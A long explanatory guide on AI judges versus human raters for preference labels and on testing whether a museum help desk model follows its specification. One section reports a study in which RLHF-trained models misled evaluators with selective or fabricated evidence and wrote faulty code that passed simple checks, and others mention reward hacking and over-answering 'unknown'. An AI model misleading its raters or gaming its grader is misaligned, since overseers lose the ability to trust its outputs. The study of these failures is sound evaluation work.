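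The small judge's average macro-F1 over six criteria was 74.5 before training, 87.9 after training on the labels alone and 90.4 with the counterfactual pairs added. Most of the improvement came from ordinary labelled examples. The best of three larger judges used without training, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 78.6, but the small judge had an advantage because its training data came from the same sources as the test. The small judge also needed a separate set of added weights for each criterion. The study did not measure whether its remaining errors favoured fluent replies.

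In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge against bias more directly. After SFT on judgments that followed a rubric, they used DPO to make the judge prefer verdicts that ignored changes in order, length and formatting. A third stage rewarded it for reaching consistent verdicts whether it scored replies separately or compared them. Agreement with human labels on one test rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. It reached 75.7% without the DPO stage, so training against these biases added only about one point on that test. The gain could be larger on pairs chosen to expose the biases, and an average over ordinary pairs would hide that.

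Written feedback gives a judge more information than a label does. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge using one- or two-sentence explanations of why an annotator preferred a reply. One copy of the judge is given the explanation, and a second copy learns to match the first's token probabilities without it. The researchers left out the positions where the explanation makes the first copy most certain, because they suspected that these encourage memorising particular words. Words that name or define criteria made up 16.7% of the judge's text but accounted for 44.4% of the training signal, so the feedback largely affected which criteria the judge chose.

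On subjective tasks, the resulting judges were 2 to 9 points more accurate than judges trained only on whether their verdicts were right. They had no such advantage on objective tasks. For the museum, explanations would probably help most with "plain tone", where the judge has to learn what the staff mean. Comparing the label with the visitor sheet is already enough to identify invented facts. Whichever training it uses, the museum should keep its audit pairs out of the judge's training data so that it can run the same audit on the new judge.

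## AI judges and human raters compared

When the museum audits its AI judge, it treats the staff's verdicts as correct. Human verdicts are the usual standard for AI judges, but people disagree with one another, miss errors and sometimes answer a different question from the one the judge answers. The museum needs to know what human labels measure before it decides where to pay for them.

### What each is asked

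Many preference datasets record which of two replies a person thought was better. The museum's judge has to choose the reply that better follows the four rules and the visitor sheet. If a rater without the sheet prefers the warm café reply and the judge prefers the curt one, neither is necessarily wrong, because the rater can't tell that the model invented the hours in the warm reply.

Similarly, the checklist study's judge was worse than a leading reward model at predicting annotators' preferences, but its verdicts improved instruction following more.

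To find out why a rater and the judge disagree, the museum can ask the rater the same question it asked the judge, with the rules and the sheet in front of her. If she switches to the curt reply, she and the judge had been answering different questions. If she doesn't, one of them is wrong or a rule is ambiguous.

Human ratings can be unclear even when researchers collect them carefully. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation, which found that studies often defined the same criterion differently or not at all, and gave raters vague instructions. They argue that agreement with such ratings is weak evidence for an AI judge, because the ratings may not measure what the researchers intended. They also cite work showing that a judge's correlation with human ratings can look artificially high when the raters are very unsure.

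### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. In this invented example, a curator and the judge each check 100 replies for made-up facts:

| | Curator passes | Curator fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 82 | 9 | 91 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 86 replies, so raw agreement is 86%. But both pass most replies, and they would often agree even if the judge never read them. A judge that passed 91% of replies at random would agree with the curator 80.3% of the time (0.91 × 0.87 + 0.09 × 0.13). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the two actually fill:

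κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.86 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) = 0.29. This is low because, as the table shows, the judge failed only four of the 13 replies that the curator failed.

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of passes. With q = 0.89, chance agreement is 0.196 and AC1 is 0.83, while kappa for the same 100 replies is 0.29. Values of the two statistics can't be compared because kappa, unlike AC1, falls sharply when one label is rare. For a rule that the model seldom breaks, the museum should first check how many violations the judge catches.

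For preference pairs in random order, chance agreement is close to 50%, so kappa is roughly twice the raw agreement minus one. Raw agreement of 78% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.56.

Errors by the human raters also limit how well any judge can score. If two raters each pick the better reply 85% of the time and make independent errors, they agree on 74.5% of pairs (0.85² + 0.15²). A judge that always picked the better reply would agree with each rater on only 85% of pairs.

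### Training on AI labels and on human labels

Agreement between AI judges and human raters matters to a developer mainly because the labels affect the model trained on them. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of label directly. (This is a different Lee from the one who led the Janus study.) RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains the reward model on human labels, while RLAIF trains it on an AI judge's labels.

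The researchers took public sets of pairs that people had already labelled and had a large Google model, PaLM 2 L, label them again. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model. People then ranked the replies without ties. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first model named, with the length-corrected percentage in brackets.

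| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against SFT | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels against SFT | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

AI labels and human labels worked about equally well. On a third task, which tested whether replies to risky conversations were harmless, evaluators rated 88% of replies harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% after SFT alone.

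The AI labels for summaries matched the human labels 78.0% of the time. Lee and colleagues compared this with an earlier estimate that people agreed with each other on 73% to 77% of the same dataset. The comparison favors the AI judge because they computed the 78.0% only on pairs where the human annotator had a strong preference, and people probably agree with each other more often on those pairs too. On the dialogue tasks, the best prompts produced labels that matched the human ones 69.1% of the time for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

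Lower agreement with people did not always mean a worse model. On held-out human preferences for helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on AI labels was right 67.8% of the time and the one trained on human labels 76.0%, yet the two final models tied. A better judge prompt seemed to help, raising agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 78.0%. People preferred the resulting model in 59% of comparisons, or 55% after the length correction, though that test included only two models.

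These results are from 2023, and current judges are stronger, but two other differences from the museum's case matter more. The evaluators judged general quality and harmlessness, not whether the replies followed a system prompt. The method also learned from tens of thousands of labels through a reward model, which can average out random mistakes, whereas a wrong label does more direct damage with ORPO.

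### Cost and consistency

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI price covered two calls to GPT-4 per pair, one in each order. They based the human price on a commercial service that charged about $0.11 per 50 words. Neither estimate included the cost of setting up the judge or training the raters, and expert raters would cost more.

Calling the AI judge many times per pair can use up much of that saving. If the museum scored both replies in a pair on five criteria, five times each, it would make 50 calls. At the 2023 price per call, each pair would cost $1.43, more than twice the price of the human label. The museum's calls would be shorter and prices have changed since, so the real figure could be far lower, but any cost comparison still needs to include the number of calls.

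Checking pairs also takes up the museum staff's time. If checking a pair against the sheet takes two minutes, 1,000 pairs take about 33 hours. The museum can spare that time once, but less easily after every round of training.

AI judges and people are inconsistent in different ways. In the same study, when the order of two summaries was swapped, PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 model did so on 56%. Averaging 16 random samples of the judge's reasoning lowered its agreement with people to between 72.8% and 76.2%, from 78.0% with one deterministic run. The randomness may have made each piece of reasoning worse, so more samples don't necessarily give better labels. The human evaluators who ranked the final models had an agreement of between 0.6 and 0.7 on Kendall's W, a scale from 0 to 1.

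Different people tend to make different random mistakes, so a majority vote among several human raters usually improves accuracy more than repeated runs of one AI judge. But the vote can't remove a bias that most of the raters share.

### People also reward confident text

One such bias concerns confident wording. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of replies from 1 to 5 and a separate group mark ten kinds of error in the same replies. They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of information in the request lowered it much less.

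This is a problem for the museum because a rater who hasn't seen its rules could mistake the reply they require, "The café's hours are not on the visitor sheet", for a refusal. Inventing the hours would then lower the rating less than the apparent refusal, even if the rater noticed the invention.

Human raters often miss factual errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did in a careful check of 300 examples, and the gap was wider for assertive replies. Crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels aren't a neutral standard, but they put more effort into checking.

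Human raters also show the halo effect described earlier for AI judges. The study included decoy replies written for a different question. An off-topic reply can still be true and consistent with itself, but crowdworkers marked the decoys down on both. Agreement between raters, measured by AC1, was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, which take more work to check.

Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, which may partly be because better replies are also more assertive. Even so, replacing the museum's judge with untrained raters would not remove the preference for fluent text.

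### Models that learn to persuade their raters

If raters reward confidence, training on their approval could teach a model to sound right without being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this happens under ordinary training. In the study, a model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which option was correct.

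Training with a reward model based on general human preferences barely improved the model's accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 46.7% to 70.2%. With a reward model made for this task, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Evaluators reported that the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or fabricated evidence. In a programming test, it learned to write faulty code that passed the simple checks people tend to run.

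In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward arguments only for being plausible. The program also cut the stories so short for the model being trained that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model couldn't learn to answer correctly from those examples, though it could still learn to sound correct.

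They repeated one of the three experiments with the full stories, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They then cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking didn't return. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text, and looks fragile. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers consider the reward model's limited information part of a realistic design. The rebuttal did not repeat the human study or the other two experiments.

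The criticism weakens the claim that standard training makes models persuasive. It weakens the finding about people less, since real evaluators did accept more wrong answers once the arguments improved. They had little chance to check the answers, because the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, and reading one in three minutes would mean reading more than 1,200 words a minute.

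Both the experiment and the rebuttal support giving the visitor sheet to whoever labels a reply, whether a person or a judge.

### Whether more time and a specification help

Raters with the rules, the sheet and enough time would probably do better, but the evidence is indirect. Wen and colleagues took their correct answers from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. On LLMBar, the set of misleading pairs, experts who knew the task was to judge instruction-following agreed 94% of the time. Hosking and colleagues recommend trained and well-motivated raters, precise instructions and several examples, but didn't test these. No experiment here changed only the time or only the specification.

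Museum staff could run a small test by putting an invented fact into half of 100 otherwise acceptable replies. One group of raters would get only the replies and answer "is this a good reply?", a second would also get the rules and the sheet, and a third would get both and have to mark the line that supports each fact. Counting the invented facts each group catches would show how much the extra information and the marking help. Staff should also test the AI judge in the same way.

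### What people still have to supply

Existing preference labels are a poor guide to what a specification should say, because a label doesn't include the reason for it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks the user to rephrase in English, and a longer one asks what the two words mean. An annotator preferred the longer reply. From that label alone, a model might infer a rule in favour of detail, but the annotator wrote that the first reply seemed dismissive.

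Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, starts from two kinds of human-written text: reasons for preferring particular replies, and general statements of how AI should behave. A language model rewrites these as short principles. The method groups similar principles and summarises the most central ones in each group. It then ranks the principles from reasons by how well they predict the annotators' choices, and those from general statements by how closely the group agrees. Bell and colleagues took five principles from each source.

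The second source matters because ordinary comparisons rarely bring up serious harms. Safety came up in 2.5% of the annotators' reasons and 10.7% of the general statements, while fairness came up in 0.7% of the reasons and 11.5% of the statements. People comparing two polite answers have little reason to mention discrimination or danger. A museum that only asked visitors to choose between replies would learn about tone, but it might never learn that wheelchair users need to know when a lift is out of order.

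In a survey of 51 people, 41 personally preferred the grounded list to one that a model had inferred from preference labels alone, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. The survey doesn't show how much the written reasons contributed, because the grounded list also drew on the general statements, which the inferred list did not use. When 50 other people rated principles one at a time, the two lists did not clearly differ on most measures, and the inferred principles scored slightly higher on fairness. People seem to have valued what the grounded list covered as a whole.

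Bell and colleagues also trained a model on each list with DPO and gave both models 100 provocative prompts. They coded the replies themselves and found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the grounded model's replies and 37% of the other model's. The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge and social bias. The researchers describe the principles as candidates that the affected people should discuss and approve before a developer uses them, because the automatic scores don't amount to anyone's consent.

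People also have to decide how ambiguous rules apply, such as whether "probably closes by then too" counts as an invented fact. An AI judge can list the arguments, but the museum has to choose because it is responsible for the result.

An AI judge given the visitor sheet can check whether a reply matches it, but not whether the sheet is right. If the east gallery began closing an hour earlier last week and the sheet wasn't updated, replies that follow it will give the wrong closing time, and only someone who knows about the change can correct them. Lee and colleagues report favourable results for AI labels but still recommend trained human experts as the standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment.

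Harms that no criterion covers are harder to assign. For example, a visitor might write that her child is missing in the building. The sheet doesn't cover this, so a reply that tells her so and gives the number 555-0142 passes all four rules. A member of staff would see at once that the reply should send her to the nearest attendant. A capable AI judge might notice too if asked openly what could go wrong, but checking only the listed criteria wouldn't lead it to mention this. The museum should have people read some replies without a checklist.

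### How much rating AI feedback can replace

One view is that AI feedback can replace most human rating. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback can fully replace human labels or supplement them, and how its use spread from preference labels to evaluation and rubric-based rewards. The best argument for replacement is that Lee and colleagues got equally good models for about a tenth of the labelling cost, using a judge that is old by current standards. Human labels also have flaws, since crowdworkers miss factual errors in confident text and a developer can't instruct thousands of past raters to stop doing so.

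Others hold that AI feedback only moves human judgement into the specification. Someone still chooses the principles, divides them into criteria, sets the weights and decides which judge to trust. The evidence that AI labels work also comes from people, who ranked the final models. On this view, a developer who reports using no human preference labels may still have made, in a few pages of text, choices that would otherwise have been spread across thousands of people.

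The second view is right about where the decisions are made, but "only moves" understates the change. The museum can read a written rule, argue about it and correct it once for all 1,000 pairs, which it can't do with a rater's private taste. Mistakes in a written rule are also more serious. One rater out of 40 who misunderstands a rule affects about 2.5% of the labels, while a badly written rule can produce the wrong label for every pair it applies to. The museum should therefore use some of the time it saves on routine labelling to write and test the rules.

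### Combining the two kinds of label

A developer can use both AI and human labels, though simply pooling them may achieve little. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summarization on both kinds of labels. The model trained with it beat the SFT model in 71% of comparisons, against 74% with human labels alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest, but did not test, other ways to combine the two, such as training on AI labels first and then collecting human preferences on the improved model's replies.

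Another approach uses a few human labels to correct the bias in many AI labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as the textbook, mentions work from this year on when this combination can recover people's preferences. For example, in the earlier table, the judge passed 91 of the 100 replies and the curator passed 87, so the judge's pass rate was four points too high. If the judge passes 92% of a further 1,000 replies, subtracting those four points gives a corrected estimate of 88%.

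The correction is useful only if the judge agrees closely with the curator. In that table they disagree on 14 replies, and the corrected estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points. The curator's 100 labels alone would give a margin of 6.6 points, so the judge's 1,000 extra labels don't improve the estimate. If the two disagreed on only four replies, two in each direction, the margin would shrink to about 4.4 points. The correction applies to the average and doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

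The museum could do that by sending the doubtful pairs to staff and leaving the rest to the judge, but a good signal of doubt is hard to choose. The audit in the previous section found that the judge favours fluent replies, yet rechecking every pair in which it chose the more fluent one would be no better than rechecking pairs at random. By that audit's numbers, the judge was wrong in 87 of the 759 pairs where it chose the more fluent reply (11.5%) and in 28 of the 241 where it chose the less fluent one (11.6%).

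Disagreement between two judges may be a better signal. Suppose they disagree on 150 of the 1,000 pairs, and those pairs contain 60 of the first judge's 115 errors. If staff relabel those 150 pairs with 95% accuracy, about 62 errors remain in the full set, and label accuracy rises from 88.5% to about 94%. Relabelling 150 random pairs would leave about 105 errors. The 60 is an assumption, so the museum should also check a random sample of the pairs on which the judges agree. Otherwise, biases the judges share would go unnoticed there.

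### A division of labour and the size of an audit

For a specification like the museum's, the work could be divided as follows:

| Work | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing rules, weights and exceptions | Staff, after asking visitors what matters to them | These are decisions about what the museum wants |
| Keeping the visitor sheet correct | Staff who know each area | The judge can't detect an error in its own source |
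| Word limit, exclamation marks, phone number | A program | The checks are exact |
| Checking facts and tone in most pairs | AI judge with the rules and the sheet | Volume, once an audit supports it |
| Pairs on which judges disagree | Staff with the rules and the sheet | Errors are probably more common there |
| Reading some chosen replies without a checklist | Staff | The rules may have missed a harm |

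The audit itself needs fewer labels than many developers might expect. To estimate a judge's accuracy p to within a margin E with 95% confidence, the number of independent, randomly chosen pairs is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

| Judge's accuracy | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81 | 323 | 897 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 | 683 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 385 |

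Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. The same label counts apply to each group of pairs separately. If the honest reply is the plainer one in 30% of pairs, a random sample of 200 contains about 60 of the pairs that worry the museum most. The museum would do better to sample 100 of these and 100 of the others, then weight the two results by how common each kind is.

Rare, serious failures need a different calculation. If staff read n chosen replies and find no dangerous one, the true rate of such replies is probably below 3/n, which is about 5% for 60 replies and 1% for 300.

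The reference labels need checking too. If one staff member labels all the pairs and gets 5% wrong, a perfect judge will appear to be only 95% accurate. Two people should label each of the 200 pairs independently, and a third should decide where they differ. If the first two are each wrong on 5% of pairs, they would differ on about 19, bringing the total to roughly 420 labels, or 14 hours at two minutes each.

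Staff can reuse the labels on the 200 pairs to test a new judge model or prompt, and need to redo only the labels a rule change affects. If they keep adjusting the prompt until the judge does well on those pairs, its score on them will overstate its accuracy, and they will need a new set of labeled pairs.

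## Testing whether the trained model follows its specification

To test whether its new model follows its rules, the museum needs to compare that model's replies with the starting model's, using the same system prompt and questions kept out of training. A falling loss and high scores from the training judge do not establish that the new model follows the rules. If the starting model does just as well with a better-written prompt, the museum can skip the training.

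### Prompts and questions kept out of training

Splitting the questions at random makes the test too easy. If "When is the café open?" is in the training set and "What time does the café close?" is in the test set, a model can pass by repeating a memorised reply. The museum should set aside whole topics, such as school visits, before it builds any preference pairs. It should also keep some questions unused until the end, so that choosing a checkpoint doesn't inflate the final score.

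A developer whose model serves many customers needs to test it with system prompts that never appeared in training. The museum has only one prompt, but it can change the phone number to 555-0199, cut the limit to 40 words and swap in another museum's visitor sheet. A model that still gives out 555-0142 has memorised the number instead of taking it from the prompt. This can happen with ORPO because it trains the model to reproduce the chosen replies, including the phone number.

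### The same question under two system prompts

The swapped pairs described earlier also work as a test. In one prompt, the visitor sheet leaves out the café, and the right reply says so, while in the other, the sheet lists the café as open from 11 am to 4 pm, and the right reply gives those hours. A model that tells every visitor to call gets half of these replies right, which may look like partial success, but it scores zero if the museum gives credit only when both replies in a pair are right.

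The museum can also compare a prompt that contains a rule with one that doesn't. *SOCpilot* (2026) describes such a test, in which models planned responses to 200 computer security incidents with and without a written policy in the prompt. In that test, the policy text slightly reduced violations by GPT-5.2 but greatly increased those by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a developer can't assume that adding a rule to the prompt helps.

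Some kinds of rule have more effect than others. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited a GPT-4o agent that guided people through reflective exercises in two studies with different prompts. Replies averaged 3.8 sentences under a vague instruction to avoid long responses and 2.3 under a two-sentence limit. Stronger wording against validating participants reduced validation from 84% of turns to 52%. But the agent did not challenge participants under either prompt, including the one that told it to. The two studies had different participants, so the prompts may not explain all of the change. For the museum, the word limit will probably be easier to teach than the plain tone.

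### Rules a program can check

A program can check every test reply for its word count, exclamation marks and the phone number. These checks cover only part of the specification. For example, the reply "Call 555-0142" passes all three but doesn't say that the sheet lacks the answer.

The museum should report how often the model's replies follow each rule and how often they follow all the rules at once. The rates for individual rules show which ones need work. The combined rate is closer to what a visitor experiences, since one broken rule can spoil a reply.

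### Counting serious violations

An average score can rise while the worst replies remain just as common. Training that makes most replies a little plainer will raise the museum's average, even if the model still tells some wheelchair users that a broken lift is working. Before the test, the staff should decide which violations count as serious, and they should report the rate of those violations separately.

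Rare violations take many prompts to measure. Suppose the starting model commits a serious violation in 8% of replies and the trained model in 5%. With 400 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.08 × 0.92 / 400 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 0.0174

The fall of 0.03 is 1.7 standard errors, short of the 1.96 usually required at the 95% confidence level. With 1,000 prompts per model, the standard error is 0.0110 and the same fall is 2.7 standard errors. If the true rates are 8% and 5%, a test with 400 prompts per model has about a 41% chance of producing a significant result, compared with 78% for 1,000 prompts.

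Giving both models the same prompts can make the test more sensitive. Suppose the starting model fails on 32 of 400 prompts and the trained model fails on 20. If both fail on 15 of the same prompts, training fixed failures on 17 prompts and introduced failures on five. The net gain of 12 is about 2.6 times its standard error, √(17 + 5). Multiple replies to one question don't count as independent prompts because they tend to fail together.

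### Behaviour without the prompt and loss of other abilities

The museum should also ask the model some questions without a system prompt. If it answers "What is the capital of France?" with "That is not on the visitor sheet", it has learned to apply the rules everywhere. This does little harm if the help desk always includes its prompt, but it matters if the museum also uses the model to draft letters.

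Tests of other abilities should cover whatever the help desk needs, such as answering in French or adding up ticket prices for a family. The museum should run them with the system prompt in place, because the prompt can affect accuracy. Yeo and Kim (2026), in *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, gave 16 models questions about images and scored each reply for correctness and for obedience to a system message. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 83.1 for correctness under a default prompt and 52.4 under the test's system messages. All the models lost roughly 30% to 70% of their accuracy. Some messages restricted what a reply could contain, which may account for part of the loss.

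Scores are lower when a reply must both obey the system message and be correct than when either quality is scored alone. GPT-5.4 obeyed 83.5% of the system messages that did not conflict with the user's request, but it scored 40.9 when Yeo and Kim gave credit for correctness only in replies that also obeyed.

### A grader from another model family

The judge that labelled the training pairs should not be the only one to grade the result, because the model may have learned that judge's mistakes. Suppose the museum's judge doesn't count "it usually opens at 10" as an invented fact. Some chosen replies will contain such phrases, and ORPO will train the model to write them. The same judge will then miss them in the test, so the measured violation rate could fall while the real one rises.

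A second judge from another model family is less likely to make the same mistake, though it needs the same audit as the first. The museum should keep the first judge's scores as well. If they rise while the second judge's scores stay flat, the model has probably learned the first judge's preferences rather than the specification.

The two judges' absolute scores are not interchangeable. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B grade the same replies from 14 models. On average, a model's pass rate varied by 7.1 points depending on the judge. Opus was the most lenient judge for 12 of the models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. But all three ranked the models in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.97.

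The museum can therefore compare its old and new models if the same judge scores both, but not if different judges do. The stable rankings don't make the training judge a safe grader, because a model trained on its verdicts may have learned its errors, which could change the model's rank.

### The comparison reply

Many tests report a win rate, which depends on the opposing replies as well as on the new model. Almost any honest answer beats the museum's warm café reply, so a 95% win rate against a model that always writes such replies would be little evidence that the new model follows its specification. A reply that breaks a rule can also win if the opposing reply breaks it too.

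Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, studied tests that compare every model with one fixed opponent, called the anchor. They tried 22 models as the anchor on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0 and compared each resulting ranking with one based on comparisons between every pair of models. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the match was 0.957 with the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B as the anchor and 0.818 with o3, the strongest model. o3 beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so those prompts didn't show which of the others was better. Very weak anchors were uninformative for the opposite reason, since they tended to lose to every other model. The choice of anchor affected the rankings about as much as the choice of judge did.

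The wasted comparisons also increase the number of prompts a test needs. If one model wins 55% of the comparisons that separate it from another, a developer needs 617 such comparisons to detect the difference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that getting that many takes 1,012 to 1,372 prompts, depending on the anchor, which is more than the benchmark contains.

They recommend avoiding an anchor when there are three or fewer models to compare or when a natural baseline exists. The museum meets both conditions, so it can compare its ORPO, DPO and SFT versions directly with one another and with the starting model.

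How ties are counted also affects the win rate. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) counts each tie as half a win. In its comparison of two training methods, one had 1,065 wins, 213 ties and 222 losses, for a win rate of 78.1%. Excluding ties would have raised the rate to 82.8%. Reporting all three counts lets readers calculate either figure.

### Reflect-Reasoning, a model for such tests

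*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these tests. The aim was to train models to follow principles they first see in the system prompt. Some of these principles came from the work on Grounded Constitutional AI described earlier, which Henry Bell also led. The trained model drafts a reply, considers which principles the draft could follow better, and decides whether to revise it. If it revises, it writes a critique and then a new reply.

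Training had two stages, neither of which used ORPO. The researchers first used SFT on examples of drafts with critiques and revisions written by GPT-4.1. They then used GRPO, with a GPT model as the judge. The judge compared each draft with the untrained model's reply and each revision with its own draft. Comparing drafts with the untrained model's replies discouraged the model from writing bad drafts to make its revisions look good.

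The test used 16 principles that came from the same sources as the 125 training principles but were not used in training. For a harder test, the researchers used principles from published professional standards in finance and medicine. Claude Opus 4.8, which is from a different model family than the training judge, compared the replies based only on the principles.

The first opponent was the untrained model with the principles in its system prompt. The second was the same model with additional prompts that led it through the drafting and revising process. On the new principles, the five trained models won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with the first opponent and 66.8% to 86.9% with the second. The last column of the table gives the percentage-point change in serious violations compared with the first opponent.

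| Model | New principles, against prompted revision | Finance, against system prompt | Medicine, against system prompt | Violations of new principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 66.8% | 70.2% | 84.2% | −5.3 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.5% | 73.2% | 88.6% | −4.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2% | 62.7% | 82.9% | −1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.0% | 51.5% | 63.0% | −2.7 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 86.9% | 82.4% | 90.5% | −8.2 |

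The judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 on every principle, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a serious violation. Violations of the new principles fell for all five models compared with system prompting. In finance and medicine, they fell significantly only for Tulu and Mistral. Qwen's finance replies won 57.2% of comparisons with prompted revision but had slightly more violations, so a higher win rate does not always mean fewer violations. The human check described next did not cover these violation scores.

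Bell and colleagues hired 162 people to compare replies from one of the small models. Where there was a clear majority, people preferred the trained model's reply in 85.3% of comparisons and the judge preferred it in 91.3%. Against system prompting, people and the judge both preferred the trained model about 96% of the time. The gap comes from comparisons with prompted revision, the stronger baseline, where people preferred the trained model about 74% of the time and the judge did so about 86% of the time. The human ratings therefore confirm the improvement over system prompting, but the judge seems to overstate the improvement over prompted revision, for which there were only 61 comparisons.

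The judge was less reliable in law. When the researchers cut the list of legal principles from 53 to 12 so that people could use it, Qwen's win rate against system prompting fell from 48.7% to 15.8%. They could not validate the judge in law, so they left those results out of the main findings and reported them in the appendix. That is reasonable, but law was also the field in which the trained models scored worst.

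Length may explain part of some wins. The final replies were on average about twice as long as those from prompted revision. When revised replies were no longer than the opponent's, Tulu and Mistral still won about three quarters of comparisons, but Olmo-3-7B won 45%, which is consistent with no advantage. The two largest models wrote too few replies that short to test. A model that tends to write longer replies would have trouble with the museum's 60-word limit.

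In the safety tests, harmful requests succeeded about as often after training as before, with or without a constitution. A bias test called BBQ revealed a more serious problem. In some BBQ questions the text gives the answer, and in others the right answer is "unknown". The researchers' constitution told the model to rely on the text and to answer "unknown" only when the text didn't settle the question. With this constitution, accuracy on the questions whose text gave the answer fell from 48.8% before training to 5.4% after, because the trained model answered "unknown" so often. Without a constitution, it fell only from 86.9% to 80.0%. The win rates didn't reflect this problem, and the museum's model could have it too.

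The same group tested a prompted version of the process in *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where a model scores its own draft on each principle and rewrites it if any score is too low. They found that this was especially good at reducing rare serious violations and had no significant effect on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The drafts and revisions could also serve as training data. Prompted revision is a useful baseline for the museum's trained model because it requires no training, although it makes every reply slower and more expensive.

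### How current models score

Public benchmarks can help the museum choose a starting model and judge what success rate is realistic. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow system prompts, using 507 conversations that averaged 11 turns and about 10 criteria. A reply passed only if OpenAI's o3-mini judged that it met every criterion. GPT-5 passed 72.8% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 67.3% and Claude 4 Sonnet 53.8%. If failures were independent, GPT-5's result would mean it met each criterion about 97% of the time. The people who wrote the conversations kept only those on which a model had failed, so everyday pass rates should be higher.

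The benchmark from Xu and colleagues includes newer models and has two parts. In one part, AI judges check requirements such as tone and audience. That part has 1,471 tasks, 529 of them with a system prompt. Models met 90.6% of the individual requirements but passed only 53.0% to 76.5% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, though it wrote the tasks and was one of the three judges.

In the other part, programs check whether replies follow unusual format rules that users add during a conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, meeting every rule in 48.4% of tasks. The average pass rate fell from 33.4% with one rule to 12.5% with three. Ten-turn conversations were no harder than four-turn ones. Reasoning before the reply raised Qwen3.5 27B's pass rate from 22.3% to 37.6%, a larger gain than using a bigger model gave.

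Current models still can't follow every rule in longer lists. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on writing essays that had to follow 10 to 160 rules, mostly about words to include or avoid. By 80 rules, no model wrote an essay that met them all.

Models differ most in how well they follow the system prompt when a user contradicts it. In Yeo and Kim's test, GPT-5.4 still followed it 83.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 75.0%, but the open model Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 60.9% to 8.4%. The judge, GPT-5-Mini, may have favoured GPT-5.4, though probably not by enough to explain the difference from Qwen. A museum that starts from an open model should have both training pairs and test cases in which visitors ask the model to ignore its rules.

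An overall score can also hide a weakness in one category. *FireBench* (2026), which covers business uses, found that none of 11 models scored above 75% overall and that each did much better in some categories than in others. The museum should therefore give its own questions more weight than a model's leaderboard rank.

### From a failed test to its cause

Each symptom below can have other causes, so the museum should read some of the failed replies before changing anything.

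| Symptom | Likely cause | Step to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the old phone number after the prompt changes | It memorised the chosen replies | Vary the prompt and sheet across pairs, and train for fewer epochs |
| It is right under one prompt and wrong under the opposite one | It could rank the training pairs without reading the prompt | Add swapped pairs |
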